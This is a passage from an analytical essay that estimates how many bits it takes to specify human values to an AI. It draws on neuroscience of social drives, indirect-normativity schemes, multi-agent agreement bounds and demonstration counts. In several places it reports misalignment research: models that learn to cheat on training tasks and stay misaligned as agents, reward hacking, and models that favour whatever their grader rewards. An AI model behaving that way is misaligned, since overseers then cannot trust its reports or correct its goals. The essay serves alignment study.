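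The 18 bits that name a feature are part of K(V|y), and the content of the concept is part of y. The formula for demonstrations makes the same division, because it takes the features as given. A machine that already represents friendship and fairness may learn ten features easily, but the formula does not include what it takes to acquire those ideas.

It is also unclear how much of V such a direction selects. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that another model generated from the same content did. The features seem to separate a villain from a helpful assistant. That distinction is useful, but a machine could make it correctly every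 time and still fail to predict how much freedom people would give up for safety.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

In a 2023 LessWrong post, Matthew Barnett argued that language models had weakened an old worry, raised by Yudkowsky and others, that it would be very hard to specify a function that scores outcomes as people would. He reasoned that because GPT-4 could already answer everyday moral questions about as sensibly as most people, something close to that function now existed, and people could inspect its answers. He did not claim that a model which understands values will therefore act on them.

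Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the old argument, which he said had always been about a machine's goals, not what it can predict. He repeated this in the 2024 note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*.

On the narrower point, the evidence favours Barnett. GPT-4o's agreement with people's choices shows that a model can supply many ordinary verdicts with no further feedback, so K(V|y) is lower than it would be for a machine that starts from nothing. But the reversed labels support Yudkowsky's distinction. GPT-4o could use the same knowledge to predict the opposite choices after a few sentences of instruction, and 18 bits were enough to pick out the feature that made Gemma 3 misbehave. If selecting human values takes few bits because the model already represents them, selecting many of the alternatives also takes few bits.

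Feedback may even select the wrong alternative. Compare a model that does what people value with one that does whatever its grader will reward. The two behave identically when the grader is right, so only the grader's mistakes can distinguish them, and predictable mistakes favour the second model. Suppose each hypothesis assigns 84% probability to the label it predicts. Each predictable mistake then multiplies the odds of the second model by 5.25, and ten of them multiply the odds by about 16 million. This calculation treats training as ideal Bayesian learning, which it is not, but it shows why a model that knows more about its graders could learn less about V from them.

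A model can also behave well in one kind of situation and badly in another. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on its training tasks. Standard alignment training made it behave safely in ordinary chat, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks on its own. One bit that selects "act on what you know about human values" is not always enough, because the model may apply it only in the kinds of situation where training supplied it. Supplying that bit separately for each of 1,000 kinds of situation would take only 125 bytes, but designers would have to think of all 1,000, including those that arise only once a model has enough power to make its mistakes irreversible.

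## Whether the brain's value machinery gives a shorter description

A language model learns about human values from what people write. Human brains produce those values, and brains grow from a genome with perhaps half a billion bits of working content. Several researchers have therefore proposed describing the machinery that generates values and using it to produce them, much as a short program can print a long table.

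Let G be the innate machinery, meaning everything about the brain that genes specify, including its learning rules and its sources of reward. Let D be the experience that shapes it, and let Q be the instructions for reading values off the brain that results. A program can run G on D and then apply Q, so

K(V) ≤ K(G) + K(D) + K(Q) + c,

where c covers the few instructions that join the parts. This holds for any G, D and Q that together produce V, but nothing guarantees that the total is small. Arguments for a short description are mostly about K(G), and the other two terms could be far larger.

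### What genes can specify

G would be long if genes specified people's values one by one. Alex Turner, an AI-safety researcher, argued in 2022 that genes cannot do this. Turner compares them to a programmer who wants an AI to value trees and plans to write a function that counts the trees in the AI's model of the world. The programmer cannot write this function before training, without knowing which parts of the network will represent trees, or how. Similarly, people learn the concept of death after birth, and nothing fixes in advance which brain cells will represent it, so genes cannot lay down a circuit that detects thoughts about death and makes them frightening.

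By the same argument, genes cannot build a detector for thoughts about cheating on a partner, helping one's family or losing status. But genes can connect a circuit to anything with a predictable location, such as the nerve cells that leave the retina, so an innate detector for cute faces could trigger a reward. Turner concludes that genes mostly specify fairly simple things, such as learning rules, their settings and some crude reward circuits.

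Genes could avoid this problem if each concept always formed in the same place relative to others. Turner replies that people who are blind from birth develop a very different layout of brain areas. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people's concept of a person forms would miss that concept in blind people, yet they care about others too. In 2022 Turner put the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events at between 3% and 8%, but raised it to 30% in October 2024 because of gradient routing, a training method that confines what a network learns from chosen data to a chosen region. If brain development does something similar, learned concepts may form in roughly predictable places.

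A professor of evolutionary psychology has criticised this picture for treating the newborn mind as too blank. The main evidence is heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that genetic differences account for. A 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 49%. Growing up in the same family typically had a negligible effect. Political, religious and moral attitudes are moderately heritable, and heritability often rises with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

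Heritability does not measure how many bits genes contribute to values. Genes specify five fingers on each hand, but most people with fewer lost them in accidents, so the number of fingers has low heritability. A single inherited number can also make many attitudes heritable. Suppose genes set only the strength of a reward for novelty, and that setting takes seven bits to specify. People with a high setting might enjoy travel, strange food and radical politics, and a twin study would find all three tastes heritable. The twin evidence rules out the view that parents simply instil values in their children, but it is compatible with a short G.

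The critic also says that Turner's argument would imply that genes cannot build a heart or a spine. This objection is weaker, because genes control where a heart forms and what it is made of, whereas the location of a learned concept depends on what the person learns. Evidence that genes influence connections throughout the cortex is a stronger objection, since Turner's argument is simplest if the cortex starts out random. But the argument does not strictly require a random start, because genes could shape the cortex in detail and still leave the location of most concepts unpredictable.

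### The steering subsystem

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has worked out what the innate machinery might contain. Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026) divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem takes up over 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex. Its outputs are random at first and become useful through experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify its logic directly.

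Each subsystem has its own inputs. Signals from the eyes go to the visual cortex, which learns to find patterns in them, and also to the superior colliculus in the brainstem, which runs fixed detectors. Mice have a brainstem circuit that makes them run when a dark shape, often a diving bird, expands overhead. Genes could not attach that reaction to the visual cortex, because nothing determines in advance which cortical cells will represent the shape.

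The steering subsystem's outputs include hormones, reflexes such as vomiting, and signals that train the learning subsystem. Of these training signals, reward matters most for values. When a person is undernourished, the steering subsystem produces hunger, lowers fertility, dulls pain and starts rewarding the cortex for getting food. The cortex has to learn where food is. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified account, squirrels and people have roughly similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's brainstem rewards high status.

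Byrnes also estimates, with low confidence, that reasonably complete pseudocode for the human hypothalamus, which is part of this system, would run to a few thousand lines. The estimate appears in *Book review*, a discussion of Gareth Leng's book on the hypothalamus. Pseudocode is an informal outline of a program. At 40 characters per line, 3,000 lines would take between 120,000 bits, at one bit per character, and 960,000 bits, at eight.

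That estimate leaves out the brainstem and the learning rules, and it assumes an informed reader. "If starving, increase the reward for eating" is one short line, but a working version has to define starvation by hormone levels and eating by signals from the mouth and gut. Wiring diagrams do not supply this detail. A 2019 study that Byrnes cites split the hypothalamus into 130 regions and reported 7,982 of the 16,770 possible connections between them. A list of those connections takes only about 2 kilobytes. But according to Byrnes, the most important divisions are between groups of cells that release and respond to different signalling molecules, and there are more than a hundred such molecules. One small region, the arcuate nucleus, contains at least a dozen of these cell groups, with largely unrelated functions.

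Recent atlases of the mouse brain give independent evidence about where innate detail is concentrated. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a 2026 review, reports that the atlases found thousands of distinct cell populations, with the greatest variety of neurons in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and other deep regions. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but repeat largely the same types. The review's explanation is that learning regions grow by copying a standard unit, while steering regions grow by adding specialised parts. Swallowing, for instance, requires dozens of muscles to contract in a precise sequence, timed to avoid breathing in food, and it is one of hundreds of such routines.

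The atlases fit Byrnes's division well, since a collection of fixed routines can't reuse its parts the way a general-purpose learner can. The review's interpretation is less independent than the data, because it credits Byrnes with inspiring the idea. The variety of cells also suggests that G may be longer than a few thousand lines. If 5,000 cell types took 1,000 bits each, they would need 5 million bits, 5 to 40 times as many as the pseudocode. Many of those bits would concern breathing or body temperature. But the review cites cases in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus made people feel despair or shame, or made them recklessly generous, so these regions affect more than bodily needs.

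### How innate circuits could produce compassion

Genes can connect hunger to a hormone level, but compassion depends on noticing that somebody else is suffering, which is a learned concept. The cortex's model of the world is a huge set of patterns, with no labels that the steering subsystem can use. One of those patterns represents an insult from a friend, for example, and something has to connect that pattern to the right innate reaction. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

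Byrnes's paper *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) sketches a way to do this. Innate visual detectors in the brainstem respond to signs of another person, such as a face. Their signals draw involuntary attention to the person and serve as training labels for the amygdala, which learns what cortical activity usually accompanies them. Eventually the amygdala can respond when somebody merely thinks about a friend, and the steering subsystem can react to the thought. This would let a simple circuit respond to a learned concept without a built-in record of where the brain stores it, so it could explain how people come to care about each other even if Turner is right. Byrnes presents it as a hypothesis. An earlier post by Byrnes, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, offers its examples only as illustrations of the kind of algorithm researchers should look for.

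*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a 2026 post by Byrnes, describes four drives that might come from one framework:

- Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering.
- Approval Reward is the same reaction when the friend is thinking about oneself.
- Schadenfreude Reward reverses Sympathy Reward for enemies, so that their suffering is pleasant.
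- Provocation Reward reverses Approval Reward for enemies, which makes people want to pick fights.

Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. In an example from Byrnes's *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), a person talking to Zoe feels good when Zoe seems to feel good, and so comes to want Zoe's approval. Byrnes traces pride, the desire for credit and respect for social norms to the same source. If that is correct, two yes-or-no conditions (friend or enemy, thinking about me or not) account for a large part of social life, and the circuit could have a short description. But *Two subsystems* allows that the circuitry behind altruism could turn out to be "a frightfully complicated mess".

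John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that anything about values that people cannot learn from their surroundings has to fit in the genome, which also has to build the rest of the body. From this limit, he concludes that the generators of human values amount to tens or hundreds of components, each about as complex as a rough face detector. If a detector takes 10,000 bits, a hundred of them take a million bits, close to the upper figure for Byrnes's pseudocode. The agreement is weak evidence because Byrnes's guess also relies on the small size of the genome, which has only about 25,000 genes to build the whole body.

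A commenter on the talk where Wentworth made this argument asked whether it contradicts the complexity-of-value thesis. Wentworth replied that it does not, because the thesis is about values and the argument is about their generators. Simple generators can produce complicated values by taking in a lot of information from the world.

### What experience adds

That reply amounts to conceding the main objection to using G as a measure of V. A short reward function does not limit the complexity of what a mind learns under it, because the mind also learns from its training data. Suppose a child's only drive is to like whatever the neighbours like, which takes 100 bits to describe. If the neighbours' tastes consist of 1,000 likes and dislikes, each decided by a coin toss, the child will end up with about 1,000 bits of values. Byrnes gives a more realistic case, in which somebody takes pride in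 knowing everything about Disney princesses because the popular older children admire that. At another school, the same drive might have produced an expert on football.

Learning does not always add bits in this way. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Its strategies are elaborate, but the rules of chess, the learning code and a string of random numbers determine all of them, and a short program can generate the random numbers. K therefore stays low however sophisticated the play becomes. A person, by contrast, learns from a world full of other people and historical accidents. A program with unlimited computing power might regenerate much of that world too from the laws of physics, but no practical designer can use such a description.

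Rough figures show how the terms compare.

| Term | What the figure covers | Bits | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| K(G) | The hypothalamus in pseudocode | 1.2–9.6 × 10^5 | 3,000 lines and an informed reader |
| K(G) | Specialised cell types | 5 × 10^6 | 5,000 types at 1,000 bits each |
| K(G) | All functional DNA | 4.4–5.7 × 10^8 | Includes the rest of the body |
| K(D) | Speech heard over 20 years | 6.6 × 10^8 | 15,000 words a day, six characters a word, one bit per character |
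| K(D) | Signals from the eyes over 20 years | 4 × 10^15 | 10 million bits per second for 16 hours a day, uncompressed |

The speech alone is larger than the working part of the genome. But a brain keeps only a small part of what it takes in. If Landauer's disputed estimate of memory is right, an adult retains about 10^9 bits in total, most of them not about values.

A designer might not need to describe anyone's particular life either. If two different upbringings lead to the same value, the program can use whichever is shorter to describe, and if any ordinary upbringing would do, the designer can use whatever records are available. Wentworth suggests giving an AI data similar to what people grow up with and applying the generators to it. The AI's values should then differ from a typical person's by no more than people in similar environments differ from each other. The experience becomes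 part of y, so the designer has to supply only G and Q.

How well this works depends on how much of V is common to everyone. Frankena's list contains things that people in many cultures value, and the twin studies found that which household someone grows up in usually has little effect. Both are evidence that much of D makes no difference. But nearly everyone grows up with a human body, adults who look after them, a language, and friends and relatives who die, so a value that all cultures share could still come from experience. Twin studies also provide little evidence about upbringings that were rare in their samples.

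One of Wentworth's commenters asks about human babies raised on an alien world with no contact with human civilisation. We don't know what they would value, but if their values would be very different from ours, much of V comes from civilisation. The commenter also contrasts Stone Age values with modern ones. Opposition to slavery became almost universal within about two centuries, far too fast for genetic change, so at least that part of modern morality needs something from D. The change may have come from better arguments applied to old feelings of sympathy, in which case it needed few new bits. If it depended on accidents of politics and economics, a program has to include them.

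### Why the reward signal is the wrong thing to maximise

The shortest possible Q would define an outcome as good to the extent that it raises the reward signals in people's brains. This would save most of the bits needed to describe experience, because the steering subsystem computes reward from a fairly short list of conditions. But it would be a disaster, because a measure that tracks something well in ordinary conditions usually stops tracking it when somebody optimises the measure (Goodhart's law).

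During evolution, food, company and success produced reward, and there were few other ways to get it. People have since found several. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* describes refined sugar, addictive drugs and social media as products that exploit innate drives, and compares them to a boat-racing AI that scored points by circling to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. An AI that maximised reward in human brains would use the most efficient method available, probably drugs or electrodes. Byrnes expects similar results from an AI with Sympathy Reward alone, such as people strapped to tables on heroin drips.

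Most people would reject that future, even though their reward signals would be very high in it. Someone who has never taken heroin can want to avoid it because it would be so rewarding. That preference is part of what the learning subsystem has learned from past rewards and its other knowledge, and V is meant to describe such preferences. A short recipe for producing values can therefore include a reward function that describes those values very badly.

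A better Q has to specify whose brain to read, at what age, and which of its responses count. Given a register of everyone alive, 33 bits are enough to pick out one of about 8 billion people, and another 15 can pick out one day in an 80-year life, but nobody can calculate which person or day to choose. Age matters even to the innate part, because puberty, body fat and social dominance all change the steering subsystem's priorities. Q also needs a normative assumption to choose between impulse and reflection, since the same brain can contain both a smoker's craving for a cigarette and a sincere wish to stop.

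### Simulating people and asking them

In one version of Q, a simulated person is asked which of two outcomes is better. The amount of computation depends on the simulation's level of detail. A human body contains about 7 × 10^27 atoms, so updating each of them every femtosecond (10^-15 seconds) for 25 simulated years would take about 5 × 10^51 updates. At 10^18 updates per second, that would take more than 10^26 years.

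Simulating the brain's algorithms could take far less computation. If 10^15 operations per second are enough to imitate a brain, simulating 25 years would take about 8 × 10^23 operations, and Meta used roughly 50 times as many to train its Llama 3.1 model in 2024. But researchers do not yet know those algorithms, and someone would also have to provide parents for the simulated child. Scanning an adult's brain would avoid simulating the upbringing and replace both K(G) and K(D) with the size of the scan, perhaps 10^13 bits if the estimate from the number of synapses is right.

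The moral harm could be a more serious problem than the amount of computation. Arbital uses the word "mindcrime" for wrongs done to minds inside a computation, and gives it as one reason to rule out the program that reruns evolution. A smaller project has the same problem if an accurate simulation of a person is conscious. Each failed attempt to raise a simulated person would harm a child, and using a fresh copy for each of a million questions would mean creating a million people and then switching them off.

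The questions need specifying too. A full description of a possible future is too long for anyone to read, so the program has to summarise it. A summary that mentioned a future society's wealth but not its loneliness would lead even a person with perfect judgement to the wrong answer, and deciding what to mention takes some knowledge of V. Q also has to specify how long the person may think, whom they may consult, and what to do if they change their mind or if the isolation starts to affect them.

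### Defining values by reference to a person

Formal schemes use the simulation only as a definition, so they don't need to run it. Paul Christiano proposed one in 2012, a form of indirect normativity. It starts with a detailed record of a particular person and uses a universal prior to define a mathematical model of how that person would respond to anything. The modelled person is then asked to write down a utility function, in an imaginary environment with enormous computing power and as much time as they want. The AI's goal is to maximise the function they would write.

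Nobody has to carry out this process, because an AI could form reasonable beliefs about what the person would conclude, such as that they would not want everyone killed. Mathematicians similarly prove facts about numbers too large to write down. The scheme also explicitly answers the question about impulse and reflection, since it counts only the person's conclusion after long reflection.

The definition might fit on a few pages, but the record has to contain enough information to single out one mind. If a mind holds 10^9 bits that the prior does not predict, and the person expresses 10 bits per second, recording that much would take nearly five years of waking hours. Brain scans could speed this up. Someone must still choose the person and design the environment, and a person who spends a subjective million years there may end up with values that few people today would recognise. Christiano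 later pointed out that some short programs may describe whole universes whose inhabitants work out that somebody is using the universal prior. Those inhabitants could reproduce the record correctly until they have a chance to influence the answer.

In 2022 Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, proposed a different scheme called PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance). The AI first looks for its precursors, agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. It then picks out its users from among them, infers what they want and helps them get it. This specifies people without a name or a location, because the AI finds them through their part in creating it.

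To infer what a person wants, Kosoy gives each possible utility function U a weight proportional to

2^-K(U) / P(U),

where P(U) is the probability that a policy drawn at random, with simpler policies more likely, would achieve at least as much of U as the person does. A utility function scores well if it is short and the person is unusually good at achieving it.

For the chess player who always loses to her daughter, the formula favors the goal of winning over all the degenerate explanations by an enormous margin. Suppose "win every game" takes 1,000 bits to specify, and a random policy plays as well as she does with probability P = 2^-5000. This goal then has a weight of 2^4000. If she wants nothing, every policy does equally well, so P is 1 and the weight is at most about 1. If she wants to lose every game, almost any policy does better than hers, so P is close to 1 and the weight is about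 2^-1000. If she wants to play exactly the moves she plays, the goal is about as long as her policy, and P is about 2 to the power of minus that length, so the weight is about 1.

PreDCA cannot determine whether she loses to her daughter out of kindness. Suppose an exception for the daughter adds 200 bits to the goal. A random policy also needs about 200 extra bits to lose to the right opponent, so the numerator and the denominator both shrink by a factor of about 2^200, and the weight hardly changes. PreDCA supplies part of the missing normative assumption, that people are fairly good at pursuing fairly simple goals, but in harder cases its results depend on small differences in description length, which vary with the reference machine.

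PreDCA reads values from the people who could have stopped the AI around the time of its creation, which answers the question about age. These users may be a very small and unusual group, and the AI would help everyone else only if the designers added a rule for that or the users themselves cared about others. The formula also gives no special weight to what a person would conclude after reflection. Both schemes are far from practical because their exact versions need computations that no machine can finish.

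### Giving an AI similar drives

Byrnes prefers to build an AI that has something like human social drives and let it develop its own values. This reduces the need for Q, because nobody has to extract a formula for V from a brain. But the AI's values would be V only if its drives, learning algorithm and experience were all close enough to a human's. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* warns against copying human instincts without thought, because they normally operate in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed.

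The designers would also have to decide which human drives to copy. Byrnes would leave out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward, which is reasonable, but the choice rests on a moral judgement about human nature rather than on neuroscience. Leaving out too much could be as serious a mistake as copying too much. Byrnes cites high-functioning sociopaths, who can answer questions about honour and justice correctly but have no desire to act on the answers. Their intelligence is normal, so the social drives must add bits to the description that a designer could omit without making the AI any less capable.

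Each drive then needs settings. Too little Sympathy Reward would make the AI indifferent to people, and too much would push it towards drugging them. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would prevent this by making the AI proud of being honest and of respecting what people want. There may be a good balance between the extremes, but nobody knows where it is. The AI also has to sympathize with the right things. If its detectors for people are too narrow, it may care about humans as little as most humans care about bacteria, and if they are too broad, it may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

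Human upbringing also includes other people who can object. Much of what Approval Reward does for human behaviour may depend on the risk of getting caught, which hardly applies to an AI far more powerful than everyone around it. Byrnes thinks pride in one's character can survive such an imbalance of power, as when somebody keeps a promise nobody else remembers, but only under certain conditions. Evidence from human history is mixed at best, and none of it comes from a mind that could rewrite its own drives or change the brains of the people whose approval it wanted.

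## How the cost grows with more objectives and more people

Most of the calculations so far treat V as a single function that comes from one person or an average of many people. A real system may have several goals, and the people it serves will disagree. The computer scientist Aran Nayebi has derived limits on how much communication is needed to reach agreement as the number of goals and people grows, and concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. Other researchers have found that a few numbers can describe much of how one person's preferences differ from another's, so 10 or 20 answers from a new user can be enough to adapt a model to them.

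### The agreement framework

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some artificial, about M objectives. Each objective is a function that gives each of a task's D possible states a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with their own beliefs and some private evidence about which state is the true one. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

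Suppose a doctor, a patient and an AI system are discussing an operation. The objectives might be a long life and freedom from pain. The state would include the diagnosis, which the doctor knows best, and how much pain the patient can bear, which only the patient knows. A person's values can therefore enter the framework as private information about the state.

Nayebi first assumes that all agents are perfect reasoners with unlimited computing power and that every message arrives intact. Even then, for some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of reaching agreement needs at least on the order of

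M N² log(1/ε) bits.

The proof appears in full in an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025). For each objective, every agent holds a private random number, and the score depends on the sum of these numbers. Take two of the agents, Alice and a robot. Alice cannot estimate the score well until the robot's messages have narrowed its number down to a small range. If the robot sends t bits, Alice can distinguish at most 2^t cases, and the probability that the two agree is at most 2ε · 2^t. Agreement therefore requires

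t ≥ log2((1 − δ) / 2ε).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 5.6 bits. Halving ε adds one bit. Nayebi then multiplies by the number of pairs of agents, which gives the N² factor, and by M, because each objective's numbers are unrelated to those of the others.

The table applies this to one person and one AI system. In the last two rows, every state needs its own objective, so M equals D.

| Objectives | M | Bits needed | Comparisons at 0.37 bits each |
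|---|---|---|---|
| A short list of safety goals | 5 | 28 | 75 |
| Frankena's list of things people value | 40 | 223 | 600 |
| One for each state, with 30 yes-or-no facts per state | 1.1 × 10^9 | 6 × 10^9 | 1.6 × 10^10 |
| One for each state, with 100 yes-or-no facts per state | 1.3 × 10^30 | 7 × 10^30 | 1.9 × 10^31 |

If everyone alive expressed 10 bits per second without a break, the last row would take almost 3 trillion years.

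### Whether "all human values" is too many

Nayebi argues that an exponentially large set of values forces exponential communication. That is right if the values are independent, but the theorem does not establish how many independent objectives people have. If every state had a separate objective, we could infer nothing about one state from a verdict on another, as in the earlier table of coin-toss verdicts. But people's verdicts on different states are related. Somebody who objects to torture on a Monday also objects to it on a Tuesday, although these are different states.

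When objectives share structure, the agents can exchange that structure instead. If all 40 items on a list depend on the same ten private numbers, sending those ten numbers settles all 40. In the extreme case, someone who had a program for V could send it. At 8 × 10^8 bits, the program would be far shorter than a list of 2^100 verdicts, though the receiver might need enormous computation to apply it. K(V) is therefore an upper limit on the number of bits anyone has to send, however many states there are.

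M also depends on how we divide values into objectives. V is a single function, so it counts as one objective, however complex it is.

The N² also needs careful interpretation, because adding up the bits for every pair of agents counts a message repeatedly when it helps several pairs at once. Suppose 1,000 people each hold a private number, with the same ε and δ as before. Adding up the pairs gives 2.8 million bits per objective. But if each person sends a coordinator a rounded number, which takes 6 bits, and the coordinator sends each person the total, which takes 16, everyone agrees after about 22,000 bits. For the objectives in the proof, the number of bits therefore grows roughly in proportion to N. It has to grow at least that fast, because each person's private number can only come from that person.

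Real systems may not need every pair to agree. An assistant with a million users has to agree with each user about that user's own requests, which makes a million pairs. If the users also had to agree with each other, there would be about 500 billion pairs.

### When the number of states matters

The general lower bound does not contain D. Nayebi proves a stronger one, of order

M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits,

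for a restricted class of methods. Here ν measures how far apart the agents' starting beliefs are. If ν is 0.1 and 30 yes-or-no facts describe a state, Dν is about 100 million, so even one objective could take 100 million bits.

Much of the communication the theorem requires comes from its restriction on the agents. Agents in this class must first reach common starting beliefs by satisfying a particular set of equations, and each bit they send can change the relative likelihood of two states by no more than a fixed factor. Without the restriction, two agents in the problems the theorem covers could identify the true state by each announcing everything they know, which would take at most 30 bits apiece. The restriction forbids this because such an announcement rules out most states completely. Nayebi considers gradual updating realistic for rational agents with limited abilities. It often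 is, but a doctor's beliefs can change at once when a patient mentions a penicillin allergy.

Nayebi also gives a method of reaching agreement, with an upper limit of order

M N² D + M³ N⁷ / (ε² δ²) messages.

Each agent's knowledge divides the states into groups, and the agent cannot tell apart the states within a group. A surprising message splits a group. N agents can make at most about ND splits for each objective, and each split may take up to N messages, which gives the first term. According to the proof, the agents' beliefs could by then have come from a common starting point. The second term covers the messages needed to bring every pair of agents within ε of each other, using a method Scott Aaronson published in 2005. The limit still holds if agents send only "high", "medium" or "low".

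This argument seems to need an extra condition. The proof assumes that as long as two agents disagree, one will eventually receive a surprising message. Suppose neither has private evidence and they start with different beliefs, so that one expects a score of 0.3 and the other 0.7. Under the framework's updating rule, hearing the other's estimate does not rule out any state for either agent, so they never agree. Many disagreements about values may be like this, with both sides knowing the same facts.

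Agents need far fewer messages when they start with the same beliefs. Aaronson showed that two such agents need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages regardless of the number of states, or 200,000 at the settings above. A model that has learned from human text may start closer to people's beliefs than the worst case assumes.

For agents with limited computing power, the figures are far larger. In one of Nayebi's examples, two agents that start with the same beliefs must agree on a single objective to within 0.5, and the formula gives a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper limit for one method, so a better method might need far fewer. The lower limit for agents that learn by sampling is more informative. If a dangerous state turns up once in a billion samples, an agent needs about a billion samples to see it once. Nayebi concludes that some reward hacking, in which a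 machine earns high scores in ways people don't want, is inevitable in a large state space, and that testers should concentrate on states where errors would do the most harm. This is good advice, but it requires testers to identify those states first.

### Specifying a few safety objectives

Because the cost grows with M, Nayebi recommends finding a small set of objectives that nearly everyone accepts. The main candidate is corrigibility, meaning that a machine lets people correct it or switch it off. A companion paper proposes five objectives, ranked so strictly that no amount of success at the assigned task can make up for disabling the off switch. In order of priority, they are to defer to people, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible changes, and do the assigned task.

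If a machine ranks its objectives in strict order and can always improve the top one a little, it will never attend to the rest. Nayebi tries to avoid this by making the safety objectives tests of the next action instead of long-term goals. For instance, waiting for approval fully satisfies the objective of deferring to people.

Five objectives are easier to agree on than 40, but each could still take many bits to specify. A rule against irreversible changes, for example, has to treat melting a snowman very differently from killing a person, though both are irreversible. Deferring to people means little if the machine can manipulate what they ask for, and telling manipulation from honest persuasion requires some knowledge of V. The machine also needs to know enough of V to do its task well. Corrigibility still reduces what designers have to get right at the start, because people can correct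 the task objective later.

### How many demonstrations are enough

The LessWrong post discussed earlier, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, bases its estimate of 20 billion demonstrations on a theorem from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004).

Abbeel and Ng study a learner that watches an expert, such as a driver. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k features, such as whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. The learner knows the features but not the weights. It estimates how much of each feature the expert accumulates over time and looks for a way of driving that accumulates the same amounts. If it succeeds, it earns about as much reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. With probability at least 1 − δ, its total reward falls short of the expert's by no more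 than ε if it sees

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where γ is the discount, as before. The factor of k arises because the errors in k separate estimates add up. To keep the combined error fixed, each estimate has to be more precise by a factor of √k, and that takes k times as many demonstrations.

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* sets ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, which means looking about 100 steps ahead. The formula then gives 1.2 × 10^8 demonstrations for 10 features and 2.1 × 10^10 for 1,000. The theorem proves only that this many demonstrations are enough, so a learner might need far fewer, although the post calls these the numbers a machine needs.

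The post also describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance. Abbeel and Ng limit the reward at each step to 1, so with γ = 0.99 the total can reach 100, and ε = 0.1 is only 0.1% of that maximum. A 10% shortfall corresponds to ε = 10, which takes 10,000 times fewer demonstrations.

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, greatly improved the dependence on k. Their learner needs

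m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where ε′ is at most ε/3. The factor of k has gone, and only its logarithm remains. This works because the sizes of the weights add up to 1, so the error in the total reward can't exceed the largest error in any one feature. Syed and Schapire believe the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's method, in which case the original formula was simply too pessimistic.

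| Features | Shortfall allowed | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.2 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.1 × 10^10 | 1.9 × 10^8 |
| 10 | 10% | 12,000 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.1 million | 19,000 |

Increasing the number of features from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the improved figure by 1.8 and the original figure by 177. This removes most of the support for the LessWrong post's claim that a machine could not learn values with 1,000 dimensions, at least when the learner already knows what the features are.

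Abbeel and Ng's learner copies the expert's results, including the effects of the expert's mistakes. Syed and Schapire's learner can do better than the expert if it knows which features are good and which are bad. Specifying this for 1,000 features takes at most 1,000 bits, but those bits encode a normative assumption.

A later paper, *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, connects this work to description length. It studies a learner that sees correct answers to questions and considers a finite set of possible reward functions. The number of demonstrations the learner needs grows with the logarithm of the size of that set. For a set of 2^K reward functions, this number grows in proportion to K, the number of bits needed to pick one out.

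### Preferences described by a few numbers

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites two experiments on models trained with human preferences as evidence that values have few dimensions. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* split people's preferences into 2,048 directions, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. Among the first 100, most of those that predicted preferences well were in the first 40. *Alignment is Localized* reproduced nearly the full effect of preference training by keeping just four components of the change that training made inside a model, although the four accounted for only about 15% of the variance.

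Differences between users also seem to have a simple structure. Most reward models score responses the same way for everybody. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal replies and another who prefers casual ones. A shared reward model scores both styles about equally, which satisfies neither user. One bit from each user, indicating which style they prefer, would solve this.

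Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, developed a method called PReF that collects such bits efficiently. It represents each user's reward function as a weighted sum of base functions that all users share:

r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 φ_1(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y),

where x is a prompt, y is a response, the φ's are the base functions and the λ's are user i's personal weights. A neural network learns the base functions from comparisons by many users. For a new user, the method has to estimate only the J weights. It chooses each question to reduce its remaining uncertainty about them as much as possible, and it needs 10 to 20 answers.

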